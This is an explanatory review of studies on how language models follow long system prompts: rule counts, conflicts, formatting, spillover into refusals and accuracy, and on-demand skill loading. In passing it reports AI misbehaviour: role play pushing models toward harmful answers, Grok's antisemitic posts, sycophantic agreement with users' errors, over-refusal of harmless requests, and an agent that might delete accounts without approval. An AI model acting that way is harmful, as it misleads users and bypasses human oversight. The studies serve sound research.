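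The researchers made shorter versions by deleting rules at random, so the average rule was equally difficult at every length. Llama 3.3 70B's follow rate fell from 88 percent with two rules to 66 percent with ten. The rate for the weakest model, Mixtral 8x7B, fell from 56 to 39 percent. Rules in the middle of the list generally did no worse than those at either end, so position doesn't explain the decline.

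That leaves the number of rules and soft conflict as the likely causes. To measure soft conflict, the researchers had the model answer the question under each pair of the prompt's rules alone and recorded how often it broke at least one of the two. They added up the results for all pairs and divided by the number of rules, n, to get the prompt's conflict score.

| Number of rules (n) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
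|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average conflict score | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
| Score divided by n − 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Correlation of score with follow rate | −0.79 | −0.63 | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.37 |

Elder and colleagues take the rising score as a sign that conflict is part of the reason models do worse with more rules. But the score rises only because there are more pairs. The sum counts each pair in both orders, so it has n(n − 1) terms, and dividing by n leaves a factor of n − 1. Without that factor, the score is about 0.23 at every length, as expected, because the pairs in the shorter prompts are a random selection of the pairs in the longer ones. Each rule in a ten-rule prompt has nine others to conflict with, compared with one in a two-rule prompt, but the score doesn't show how many of them conflict.

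The score also counts failures unrelated to conflict. If the model breaks a difficult rule half the time when given that rule alone, every pair containing it will score at least about 0.5, even if the other rule is trivial. The average score can be explained without any conflict. If a model follows each of two unrelated rules 88 percent of the time, it will break at least one of them in about 23 percent of its replies (1 − 0.88²).

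The correlations are better evidence because they compare prompts with the same number of rules. Prompts with higher scores had lower follow rates at every number of rules. With two rules, the score and the follow rate come from almost the same test, so the strong correlation is unsurprising. With ten, the correlation is −0.37, so the score accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in follow rate between prompts. Some of that may also be due to difficult rules, which raise the score and lower the follow rate.

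Elder and colleagues suggest two reasons why the correlation weakens. First, some conflicts involve three or more rules. For example, limits on words, sentences and words per sentence may be manageable in pairs but not all together. Second, models may struggle with the number of rules itself.

### Repairing a reply after the model has written it

Models break some rules that they could have satisfied. Elder and colleagues tested this with Instruction Boosting, in which a model rewrites its first reply. In the simplest version, a language model checks which rules the reply broke and then repairs the reply. In the most successful practical version, the model writes five revisions, and the checker picks the one that seems to satisfy the most rules.

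With ten rules, using a checking model to choose among five revisions raised Llama's follow rate from 66 to 70 percent. When a program that checked the rules exactly chose instead, the rate reached 75 percent, so at least some of the failures were avoidable. The model did worse than the program because its checks were right only 73 percent of the time.

Revising an existing reply worked better than writing five new ones, and explaining the violations to the model didn't help. But with ten rules, seven of the 538 revised replies no longer addressed the question, although the originals had. A company would also pay for several extra model calls per answer, which may be too much for a gain of four points.

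### Prompts that no reply can satisfy

Unlike the study by Elder and colleagues, *Instruction Stacking Collapse* deliberately left hard conflicts in its prompts. Of its 24 rules on matters such as format, length and content, it used the 22 that a program could check. Each prompt combined up to 20 of these at random. For each prompt length, three models answered ten questions under each of 30 combinations.

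| Number of rules | 1 | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, follow rate | 96% | 83% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, follow rate | 96% | 82% | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini, follow rate | 96% | 85% | 26% | 20% |
| Average number of impossible pairs | 0 | 0.6 | 7.8 | 12.3 |

The last row follows from how the researchers drew the rules. The 22 rules form 231 pairs, and they class 15 of these as impossible to satisfy together. Nine of the 15 involve a rule that the reply must be valid JSON, a data format that has no headings or bullet points. A random selection of 20 rules contains any given pair with probability (20 × 19)/(22 × 21), or 82 percent, so it contains about 12 of the 15 impossible pairs on average.

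Part of the decline is therefore built into the test. A model could satisfy at most 18 of the 22 rules (82 percent), by giving up JSON, lower case, the code block and one of two incompatible length limits. If it wrote JSON, it could satisfy at most 12 (55 percent). These percentages are about the same for a typical set of 20 rules.

With 20 rules, Sonnet left 40 percent of them unsatisfied, and nearly half of that was unavoidable. GPT-5-mini left 80 percent unsatisfied, which the choice of JSON can't fully explain. Its results also depended on the task. On programming problems with the same rules, it left 56 percent unsatisfied, about the same as Sonnet did on those problems.

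Models may also have abandoned more rules than they needed to. In one example with eight rules, GPT-5-mini wrote valid JSON and broke four other rules. The researchers attribute all four failures to the JSON format, but they list only two of the broken rules as incompatible with it. The other two required a short first line and lower case. A JSON reply can satisfy both if its first line contains only a bracket and all its text is in lower case.

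### Measuring conflict between pairs

The same study has a better measure of soft conflict than the SCALEDIF score, because it takes into account how difficult each rule is alone. If P(A) is the share of replies that satisfy rule A when it is the only rule, and P(A and B) is the share that satisfy both rules when the prompt contains A and B, the interaction is:

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

The product is the share one would expect if the rules didn't affect each other. A negative result means the pair fails more often than expected. Sonnet always followed the rule to use exactly five bullet points and the rule to include a section of assumptions when it was given each one alone. When given both, it never followed them together, so the interaction was 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. A reply could satisfy both by putting all five bullet points in the assumptions section, so this is a soft conflict.

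The researchers report soft conflicts in about 12 percent of the 216 pairs that a reply could satisfy. This estimate lies outside their 95 percent confidence interval, which runs from 4.6 to 11.6 percent. The estimate does match their count for Sonnet, 26 of 216 pairs, so the error may be in how they calculated the interval. Until they correct it, the estimate's uncertainty is unknown.

Some rules made others easier to follow. Sonnet followed 42 pairs of rules better than expected, and about as many worse than expected if the impossible pairs are included. For example, requiring a certain section often helped the model name sources, perhaps because the section gave it a place to put them.

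The study's main text attributes the decline to interference between rules, but GPT-5-mini's follow rate fell the furthest even though it had the fewest conflicting pairs (36, compared with 41 for Sonnet and 48 for Gemini). An appendix attributes GPT-5-mini's decline to accumulation rather than to a larger number of conflicts. Tests on pairs can't detect conflicts among three or more rules, so conflict may play a larger role than these counts suggest.

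Even a real contradiction doesn't always affect what a model does. In some of McMillan's sessions, a second file banned ordinary comments inside functions, which contradicted the target rule to start each function with one. Sonnet followed the target rule in 64.1 percent of functions with the ban and 63.7 percent without it. The model may have treated the required comment as an exception, because the rules look like a general ban and a special case, and the prompt explained that a code-audit system needed the comment. By contrast, when He and colleagues added a requirement that directly contradicted an existing one, models satisfied the original requirement significantly less often.

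### Rewriting the prompt without changing its rules

A company that can't remove rules can still rewrite them. In the last experiment in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Sonnet rewrote each list of rules before any model had to follow it. It grouped the rules by subject, merged those that overlapped, and added a precedence rule where two conflicted. It was not allowed to add or remove requirements.

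Across prompts with 8 to 20 rules, the rewriting raised the follow rate by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Sonnet itself, the average change was −1.2 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers also tested two controls. One made the original prompt longer without rewriting the rules, and the other sorted the rules by subject but left their wording unchanged. With 20 rules, the follow rates were:

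| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63% | 45% | 20% |
| Rewritten | 56% | 50% | 32% |
| Original with added text | 49% | 48% | 21% |
| Original in a new order | 50% | 46% | 21% |

The controls show that GPT-5-mini benefited from the rewriting itself, since neither adding text nor changing the order helped it much. Gemini's result is less clear at this length, because adding text alone produced more than half of its gain.

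Surprisingly, added text lowered Sonnet's follow rate by 14 points, and the new order lowered it by almost 13. The researchers suggest that a strong model works out a list's structure by itself, so explicit structure adds little, but that doesn't explain why merely sorting the rules did so much harm. The loss from added text conflicts with McMillan's finding that the same model followed a simple rule about equally well in short and long files. Length may matter more when a model is already struggling with many rules, but neither experiment tested this.

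Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that rewriting would recover at least half of the lost compliance, with a standardised effect size of at least 0.5. The prediction failed for every model. GPT-5-mini had the largest effect size, 0.43, but still broke about two-thirds of its rules in the longest prompts.

They also tested nine models from three companies and found that weaker models gained more from rewriting, with a correlation of −0.85 between the original follow rate and the gain. Some of this correlation may be an artefact, because the gain is the new rate minus the original one, so a model with an unusually bad first result will tend to show a larger gain. They ran this test only at 20 rules and did not repeat it.

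All the original prompts were random lists of rules. The researchers didn't compare the rewritten versions with a prompt by a competent human editor, so a team that already groups related rules and resolves contradictions may gain much less from rewriting.

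## Do headings keep a section's effects to its own subject?

Companies also group rules by subject so that different people can edit them. The kitchenware shop's marketing department maintains the "Tone" section and expects edits there to change only how the assistant sounds. Spillover is a change in behaviour outside the edited section's subject. For example, a tighter length limit might lead the assistant to leave out the reasons for its refusals.

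Experiments show that instructions on identity, tone and answer style can change what a model refuses and how often it answers correctly. Most of these experiments replaced the entire prompt, so they provide much less evidence about how often editing one line of a long prompt has such effects.

### How a model processes a heading

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. In each layer, it revises that list using attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The main fixed restriction is that a token can't use information from later ones. Some models also limit attention in certain layers to nearby tokens, but no standard design restricts attention by heading.

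A heading adds a few tokens to the prompt. The word "Tone" in "# Tone" can affect how the model processes a rule beneath it. The model may then give that rule less weight in refund decisions, but the heading doesn't guarantee this.

Some spillover would occur even if a model understood every heading perfectly. The rule "Always answer in two sentences" is under "Tone", but a refusal is also an answer, so a model that keeps its refusals to two sentences is following the rule. A length limit can also affect accuracy, because a model with no separate reasoning phase has to reason in its reply, and a short reply leaves little room for that.

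*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes one method of marking text by type inside the model, Instructional Segment Embedding (Wu et al., 2025). The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the method adds a second list to it, chosen by the type of text. Every token then carries the label, whereas a heading appears only once, at the top of its section.

A company that only writes prompts can't use this method, because it requires changes to the model. The types correspond to sources, such as system instructions and user messages, so the shop's refusal and tone sections would have the same type. Developers could give each subject its own type, but the label would still only be a stronger cue, since tokens could draw on text of every other type.

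### Markdown, plain text, prose or a table

*Prompt Design at Scale*, a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, found no reliable advantage for Markdown over plain text in how well models follow rules. One might expect an advantage if headings helped models to keep rules apart.

Five models wrote short essays with 10 to 160 rules to follow. The rules were written in Markdown, as the same lines without the markup, as running prose, or as a table. They appeared either in the system prompt or in the user's message, before the task. Each model wrote 20 replies for each combination, 4,800 in total, and a program checked every rule.

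| Model | All rules satisfied, 10 rules | All rules satisfied, 40 rules | Markdown compared with plain text, 160 rules | User's message compared with system prompt, 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 24% | +1.2 points | no clear difference |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 12% | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 31% | −0.8 | −8.7 |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 9% | −0.7 | −1.8 |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 10% | −4.8 | +5.1 |

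The last two columns compare follow rates. Most of the differences between Markdown and plain text are small, and for most models the format that did better changed as the number of rules grew. Qwen 35B was the most consistent exception, doing better with plain text at five of the six list lengths.

Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only model whose follow rate changed much when the rules were written as prose or in a table. With 40 rules, its follow rate was 18 points lower in prose than in plain text. With 80, it was 11 points lower in prose and 15 points lower in a table. Many of the failed replies contained only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal check of the rules, with no essay. The other four models stayed within 2.5 points of their plain-text results at these lengths.

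In most of the models, placement mattered at least as much as the choice between Markdown and plain text, but the direction of its effect varied. The preprint concludes more broadly that placement matters about as much as format. That is doubtful for Gemini, which lost twice as much from prose at 40 rules as from placement at 160 rules.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about spillover, because all the rules concerned the wording and form of one essay, so the headings had no separate subjects to keep apart. It shows that markup doesn't reliably help models follow rules, but it didn't test whether a tone rule affects refusals.

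### Format in very long contexts

A second experiment in the same preprint tested whether format affects how well models find facts. A program generated descriptions of 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the answers from training. The models received between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of this material, or at most 128,000 for the three models with shorter contexts, and answered questions about it. Some questions contained a false statement, and others were about facts the text didn't give.

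Every model recalled 98 to 100 percent of the facts in every format at lengths up to 64,000 tokens. The longest system prompt that the Washington Post reported was 27,000 words, or roughly 36,000 tokens. Format is therefore unlikely to determine whether these models can find a single fact in a system prompt.

Recall differed between formats in longer texts, but no format was best for every model. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 38 percent of the facts from plain text and 82 to 87 percent from the other formats. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 recalled 87 percent from plain text, 82 percent from tables, and 67 percent from both Markdown and prose. The preprint's discussion wrongly calls the table format the worst or joint worst for Sonnet at that length.

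Much of Sonnet's loss came from declining to answer. In three-quarters of its failures with Markdown at the longest setting, it said it lacked the information. Haiku's refusal rate on questions containing a false statement rose from zero at 2,000 tokens to 90 percent at 128,000. No model invented a missing fact in 5,760 attempts, but this is limited reassurance because a model that declined every question would also achieve it.

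The same facts also took about 26 percent more tokens in Markdown than in plain text, and 37 percent more in a table.

### Refusals: better judgement or more refusing?

When a safety rule raises the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, the model may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may be refusing more requests of every kind. The second is a form of spillover, because a rule about harmful requests changes how the model treats harmless ones.

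Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

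Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests (H = 0.90) and 10 percent of harmless ones (F = 0.10). Its d′ is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, and its c is 0. The company then adds a stricter rule that raises H to 0.96, for which z is 1.75. If d′ is still 2.56, z(F) is 1.75 − 2.56 = −0.81, so F has about doubled, to 0.21. If 20 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, the model now refuses about one more harmful request and about 106 more harmless ones per 1,000.

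In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found that system prompts mostly have this second effect. They tested 13 models on the same requests under each of 72 short prompts. Each prompt had one priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking about unclear ones. They wrote each priority at three levels of detail, with three wordings per level.

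All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that put refusal first (average c of 0.30) than under prompts that put answering first (0.55). The prompts' effects on d′ were smaller and differed between models. The priority accounted for 29 percent of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8 percent of the variation in d′.

More detailed prompts also made models refuse more readily. Average c fell from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for explicit ones with a fallback, while d′ barely changed. This corresponds to a rise in refusals from about 75 to 80 percent of harmful requests and from about 5 to 6 percent of harmless ones. The wording may explain part of this, since many of the fallback versions mention refusal even when the prompt's priority is something else, such as answering directly.

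If the shop's lawyers write a longer rule on dangerous products, they should also check how the assistant handles ordinary questions about boning knives, because a rise in refusals of harmful requests doesn't show that the model has become better at recognising them.

The requests stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the system prompt. But each system prompt was only a few sentences long, and the same sentences might have less effect as one section of a longer prompt. The strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each received only 28 to 30 of the requests used for these measures, compared with 850 for the ten open-weight models. A small language model classified the replies, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on 69 percent of a sample of 105.

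### Identity and harmful answers

An identity section can affect refusals without mentioning them. Evidence comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which examined three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used system prompts to have each model play 275 roles, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it generates a reply. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the model's ordinary behaviour to get a direction. They used this direction, the Assistant Axis, to measure how close a reply was to the default assistant. Replies given as a consultant or reviewer were close to the default, while those given as a ghost or bard were far from it.

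The test of the effect on refusals combined the 275 roles with ten harmless opening questions, giving 2,750 openings. After each opening, the model received each of 440 harmful requests in separate trials. The further its first reply was from the default assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer to the request. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52 in strength, so distance accounts for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation.

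The content of the role also mattered. Models playing demons gave more harmful answers than models playing angels, though both roles are about equally far from the default assistant, and some distant roles did no harm.

A further experiment supports the idea that leaving the default character causes the harmful answers, which the correlation alone doesn't show. The researchers stopped the activations in Qwen and Llama from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis. Harmful answers to prompts designed to misuse role play fell by nearly 60 percent, and the models did about as well as before on four tests of ability.

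The shop's line "You are the assistant of an online kitchenware shop" is probably close to Qwen's default character. A marketing team that turned the assistant into a pirate would take a greater risk, since pirates are among the roles least similar to that default. The study doesn't show what would happen if a company edited only the identity line of a longer prompt, because the role was the entire system prompt, with no refusal section that might have prevented the harmful answers.

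An identity section also doesn't fix the model's character for a whole conversation. In simulated conversations without a system prompt, the models stayed close to the default assistant while helping with programming, but moved away from it when users described emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted how close a model was to the default assistant much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply.

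### Warmth and accuracy

Tone can affect accuracy, but the best-known evidence comes from training rather than instructions. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to give warmer replies. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, and they became more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when users expressed sadness.

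*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes this explanation. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained models on ordinary conversations, with and without rewriting the replies to sound warm. Training on the unaltered replies did comparable or greater damage. For example, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics by 14 points, while training on the warm replies raised it by 2. Much of the loss in such experiments may therefore come from the choice of training conversations.

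However, when they used training material closer to the tests, uniform warmth lowered an honesty score by 9 to 23 points across all three models. A tone adapted to each kind of task did better in every case.

Shi and colleagues also tested instructions, which are more relevant to a tone section. They ran both GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B through 11 tests under each of eight system prompts, which ranged from one that asked for direct answers without emotional language to one that put emotional connection first.

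| Test and model | Direct, unemotional prompt | Prompt for warmth in all replies |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, GPT-4o mini | 73% | 62% |
| School mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 65% |
| Medical reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 22% |

GPT-4o mini's mathematics score also fell steadily as the prompts became warmer, from 91.5 to 84.6 percent. With a prompt that asked for warmth only with emotional content, the mathematics score stayed within about a point of the original, and the model got its best result on general knowledge.

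Llama's gain in mathematics shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of tone. Shi and colleagues suggest that the longer, more detailed warm prompt gave the model a structure for its reasoning. The comparison prompt may also have lowered the model's score, because a small model that answers directly may leave out the working it needs. The general-knowledge test required a match with a fixed answer, so GPT-4o mini may also have lost some points for putting warm phrasing around correct answers.

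Changing the tone prompt changed accuracy in both models, by as much as 26 points. But the prompts differed in length and detail as well as warmth, and each was the whole system prompt rather than one section of it. Both models are also old and fairly weak. The results support testing a new tone section on factual questions, but they don't show whether accuracy will rise or fall.

None of the eight tone prompts undid the models' existing tendency to agree with users' mistakes either, though one combined warmth with explicit rules against such agreement. Under the most successful prompt, GPT-4o mini still gave the agreeable answer to 89 percent of the questions that tested this, and Llama to 77 percent.

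### A reasoning method among other instructions

Spillover can also disable an instruction that works well alone. Jo develops InterviewMate, a program that suggests answers to people in job interviews. Its prompt includes an instruction for the model to answer questions by working through the four STAR steps (situation, task, action and result).

Jo tested the method on one puzzle, in which a person wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In an earlier study by Jo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered correctly without a system prompt, but did so in 85 percent of trials with a ten-line prompt built around STAR.

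In the newer study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 20 trials with the ten-line prompt, and in all 100 trials of a later check. It did much worse with InterviewMate's full prompt, which has more than 60 lines and already contained the same four steps. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one job applicant's profile filled in, and in six with another.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may make the model state a conclusion before it reasons. The model builds on each token it has already written, so an early "walk" makes it more likely to defend walking. In one manual test, the model first recommended walking, went through the four steps, noticed that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

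The main results only partly fit this explanation. If the model had reasoned correctly but too late, its replies would usually have mentioned that the car must be at the car wash. None of the 20 replies with the first profile mentioned this. Seven replies with the second profile did, and five of those still failed to give the right answer, so late reasoning could explain at most a few cases.

Other instructions in the full prompt could also be the cause. One sets most answers at 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps, and another has the model speak as a job applicant. Jo also mentions an instruction to put the point first, but the prompt printed in the paper's appendix doesn't contain one. The experiment didn't remove lines individually, so it can't show which one caused the harm.

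The result comes from one puzzle, one family of models and one product, and the model ran without its separate reasoning mode. With that mode on, it could work through the steps before writing its first visible word, which might prevent the failure. Still, the experiment shows that testing a section alone can be a poor guide to how it will work in the full prompt.

### The lines behind Grok's posts

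The clearest case from a deployed product is Grok's antisemitic posts on X in July 2025. That month, xAI publicly blamed a change to the bot's instructions that had been live for 16 hours. The company reported that it had run ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed, and had traced the behaviour to a few lines.

One instruction told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, a line xAI later removed. Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. By xAI's account, these instructions on tone led Grok to go along with extremist posts in a thread instead of responding responsibly or declining to respond.

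This is the only case here in which someone reports isolating particular lines in a working prompt. Outsiders can't check the finding because xAI published no results from its tests. The company also named several lines without showing how much harm each would have done alone. A model with different training might have followed the same lines without producing such posts.

### When changing the prompt makes little difference

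Some changes to a system prompt have no visible effect on other behaviour, but stored facts about the user can affect answers that don't call for them. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied system prompts that contain such facts. In one test case, a user who is afraid of deep water asks for deep-sea documentaries. Models brought up the phobia and warned the user, who had asked only for films.

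Across 18 models, the median failure rate on 200 such cases was 53 percent, ranging from 4 percent for GPT-5.2 to 91 percent for a Qwen model. A model failed a case if any of its three replies used an irrelevant fact inappropriately. These rates overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that would cause failures. When they randomly swapped the stored facts between cases, failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Text on one subject seems to affect another mainly when the two share a word or theme.

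They then repeated 50 of the cases under three general system prompts, modelled on those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The choice of prompt had no systematic effect. GPT-5.2 failed in 12, 8 and 16 percent of cases respectively, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 38, 50 and 38 percent. On a separate set of questions testing whether stored beliefs led models to agree with users too readily, GPT-5.2 failed 58 percent of the time under all three prompts.

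This null result makes a large effect of the overall prompt style unlikely, at least on these behaviours. It can't rule out a moderate effect, since a ten-point difference can easily arise by chance with 50 cases. To save money, the researchers had also cut instructions unrelated to the test from the prompts, and those are the ones whose spillover a company would most want to know about.

Instructions about the stored facts themselves made a clear difference. Pulipaka and colleagues compared guidelines that told models to use the facts in every reply, to ignore them by default, or to judge which were relevant to the request. The first kind led to many intrusions, and the second to many failures to use helpful facts. The best relevance guidelines gave a better balance, though most of the improvement came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

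A company can apply the same idea to its other sections by stating each rule's scope in the rule itself. The shop, for example, could exempt refusals from its length limit. Unlike a heading, such an exception specifies what the model should do when a reply involves both subjects, though Pulipaka and colleagues did not compare such wording with headings.

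## Is it better to load instructions only when they are needed?

Leaving a rule out of the model's context until a task calls for it is the surest way to keep that rule from affecting other subjects, and it also gives the model fewer rules to follow at once. But the model may never receive a rule it needs. In tests from 2026, agents often failed to load the right modules, even with only five to choose from. The most direct comparison with instructions that are always loaded found no measurable difference in how many tasks agents completed, but it could have detected only a very large difference.

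### From a description to the full text

Suppose the kitchenware shop moves its longer policies into on-demand modules. The permanent prompt might then look like this:

```
You are the assistant of an online kitchenware shop.
Do not offer discounts that the shop has not advertised.
Answer in two sentences, or more if you are refusing a request.
```

Load a module before dealing with its subject:
- returns: refunds, exchanges and damaged goods
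- gift-cards: buying, using and replacing gift cards
- knives: age checks and delivery rules for knives
```

The descriptions take up a few dozen tokens, while the policies may run to several pages. When a customer writes that a gift card doesn't work, the model first generates a request for the gift-card module. The program that runs the model inserts the module's text into the context, and the model then writes its reply.

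Coding agents load skills in much the same way. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four such programs, including Claude Code and Codex. At the start of a session, each program scans certain directories and gives the model only the names and descriptions of the skills it finds there. The model then decides which skills apply. The same model may choose differently in another program, because the program determines which directories to scan, how to present the descriptions and how many of them fit.

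A router, a separate component that runs before the model answers, can make the choice instead. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSkill*, describe one in detail. A language model first rewrites the user's latest message as a search query that makes sense on its own. "And if I've already used it?" might become "refund on a used knife". The router then gives each module two scores between 0 and 1, one for similarity of meaning and one for shared words, and combines them:

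relevance = λ × meaning score + (1 − λ) × word score

The weight λ is also between 0 and 1. The router inserts the highest-scoring modules that exceed a set threshold, and if none does, the model answers without a module. The answering model is also instructed to ignore any module that doesn't match the request. A rule can therefore be lost either because the router leaves it out or because the model ignores it.

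Loaded text usually stays in the context. According to Anthropic's documentation, a skill in Claude Code enters the conversation as a single message and remains there for the rest of the session. When the conversation gets too long, the program replaces it with a summary and adds the loaded skills back, starting with the most recently used. It keeps only the first 5,000 tokens of each skill, so rules near the end of a very long skill are lost. It also keeps only 25,000 tokens in total, so five long skills leave no room for older ones. Mason suspected a similar loss of saved preferences in Gemini CLI. A system prompt isn't normally lost this way, because the program sends it again with every request.

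### Rules that have to be there beforehand

On-demand loading works only if the model can recognise that it needs a module. This is usually easy for a gift card module, because customers mention gift cards. It is harder for rules about what to refuse, because the request often seems acceptable without the rule. If a customer asks whether the shop could "do something about the price", a model without the discount rule has no reason to look for it and may offer 10 percent off.

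Limits on destructive actions have to be permanent for the same reason. An agent that cleans the shop's customer database may treat deleting duplicate accounts as a routine step. If the rule that requires human approval is in a module on deletions, the agent has to recognise the danger before it receives the text that describes it. Loading the module after the deletion won't restore the accounts. This supports Mahesh's advice to keep safety boundaries in the permanent prompt.

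Agents may also ignore a policy file that they could easily open. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents without a reminder opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. The count excludes AGENTS.md, which the agents always received.

Rules on tone and length also have to be permanent because they apply to every reply. The model would have to load them every time, so the shop would save nothing by loading them only when needed.

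Many policies contain both a prohibition and a procedure, and the shop can store them separately. The permanent prompt can keep the rule "Do not promise a refund before loading the returns module", while the module holds the details about receipts, deadlines and return labels. The shop can also have a program insert the returns policy whenever the model tries to use the refund tool, so that the model doesn't have to decide when to load it.

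Claude Code lets developers mark a skill so that only a person can start it. Anthropic recommends this for procedures with side effects, such as deploying code. But the setting only stops the model from loading the instructions by itself. The model's permissions determine whether it can run the same commands without them.

### A break-even formula

Whether on-demand loading makes the model follow a module's rules more often depends on three rates:

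- r is the probability that the model has the right module in its context when it needs it.
- s is the rate at which the model follows the module's rules once it has loaded them.
- m is the rate at which the model follows the same rules when all the instructions are permanently present.

With on-demand loading, the model follows the rules at a rate of r × s. Loading on demand therefore wins when:

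r × s > m, or equivalently r > m / s

The follow rates in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* can serve as an illustration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a follow rate of 0.827 with five rules and 0.621 with 16. If on-demand loading reduced the rules in the context from 16 to five, r would have to exceed 0.621 / 0.827, or about 0.75. A model that failed to load the right module a quarter of the time would gain nothing. The same study's other two models have lower thresholds because they lost more as rules were added:

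| Model | s (5 rules) | m (16 rules) | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

A company shouldn't use these numbers as targets. The prompts with 16 rules contained almost eight impossible pairs on average, so the numbers overstate the benefit of a short list for a company that has already removed its hard conflicts. By contrast, McMillan found that Sonnet followed a simple rule about equally well in files of 25 and 500 lines. If m is as high as s, loading on demand can at best do equally well.

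The formula also assumes that a model never follows a rule it hasn't received. In practice, it will follow some of them by default, such as a rule to be polite. If d is the rate at which it does so, the condition becomes:

r > (m − d) / (s − d)

With Sonnet's figures and a d of 0.3, r only has to exceed about 0.61. But a model is very unlikely to guess that the shop accepts returns for 45 days, so d is close to zero for that rule and the threshold stays near 0.75.

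The model is more likely to miss a module when a request needs several. If a request needs two modules and the model loads each with a probability of 0.75, independently of the other, it will load both only 56 percent of the time.

The formula leaves out a benefit to the permanent rules, which compete with fewer other instructions when most modules stay out of the context. This benefit does not depend on whether the model loads the right module. A company might reasonably accept somewhat worse compliance with its rarely needed gift-card rules in exchange for better compliance with its permanent rule on discounts.

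### How often agents load the right module

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, measured what happens when agents have to choose skills themselves. They used 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark whose tasks come with hand-written skills. In one task, the agent has to identify days of flooding from water-level data, and three skills together almost spell out the solution. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, attempted each task three times under each condition:

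| Skills available to the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 35.4% |
| The right ones, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| The right ones, loaded at the agent's discretion | 51.2% |
| The right ones plus distracting ones, five in total | 43.5% |
| The top five from a search of 34,000, right ones included in the search | 40.1% |
| The top five from the same search, right ones removed | 38.4% |

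Opus loaded all the right skills in 49 percent of runs when no others were available, and in 31 percent when distracting skills were added. Both figures are far below the 0.75 in the illustration, but they are a stricter measure than r because they count only runs that loaded every right skill. Opus still kept about four-fifths of the benefit of forced loading in the first case and two-fifths in the second, so it evidently didn't need every skill for every task.

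A high loading rate doesn't guarantee a benefit either. When the right skills were available, Kimi K2.5 loaded at least one in 86 percent of runs, compared with 62 percent for Opus. But Kimi completed about 39 percent of the tasks whether or not it was told to load all the skills. In the formula's terms, its problem was probably s rather than r.

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of skills available to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 from five to 100. They measured precision, the share of the skills an agent used that were right for the task, and recall, the share of the right skills that it used. Average precision fell from 30 percent with five skills to 3 percent with 100. Recall, which is closer to r, was still between 54 and 74 percent with 100 skills.

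So the agents found many of the right skills, but they also opened many wrong ones, which added the irrelevant text that on-demand loading is supposed to avoid. Even so, they completed 36 percent of the tasks with five skills available and 39 percent with 100. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a related skill can still provide part of a useful procedure. Company policies are less likely to work this way, because an agent that needs the rules on returns can't use the rules on gift cards instead.

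### Large libraries and similar modules

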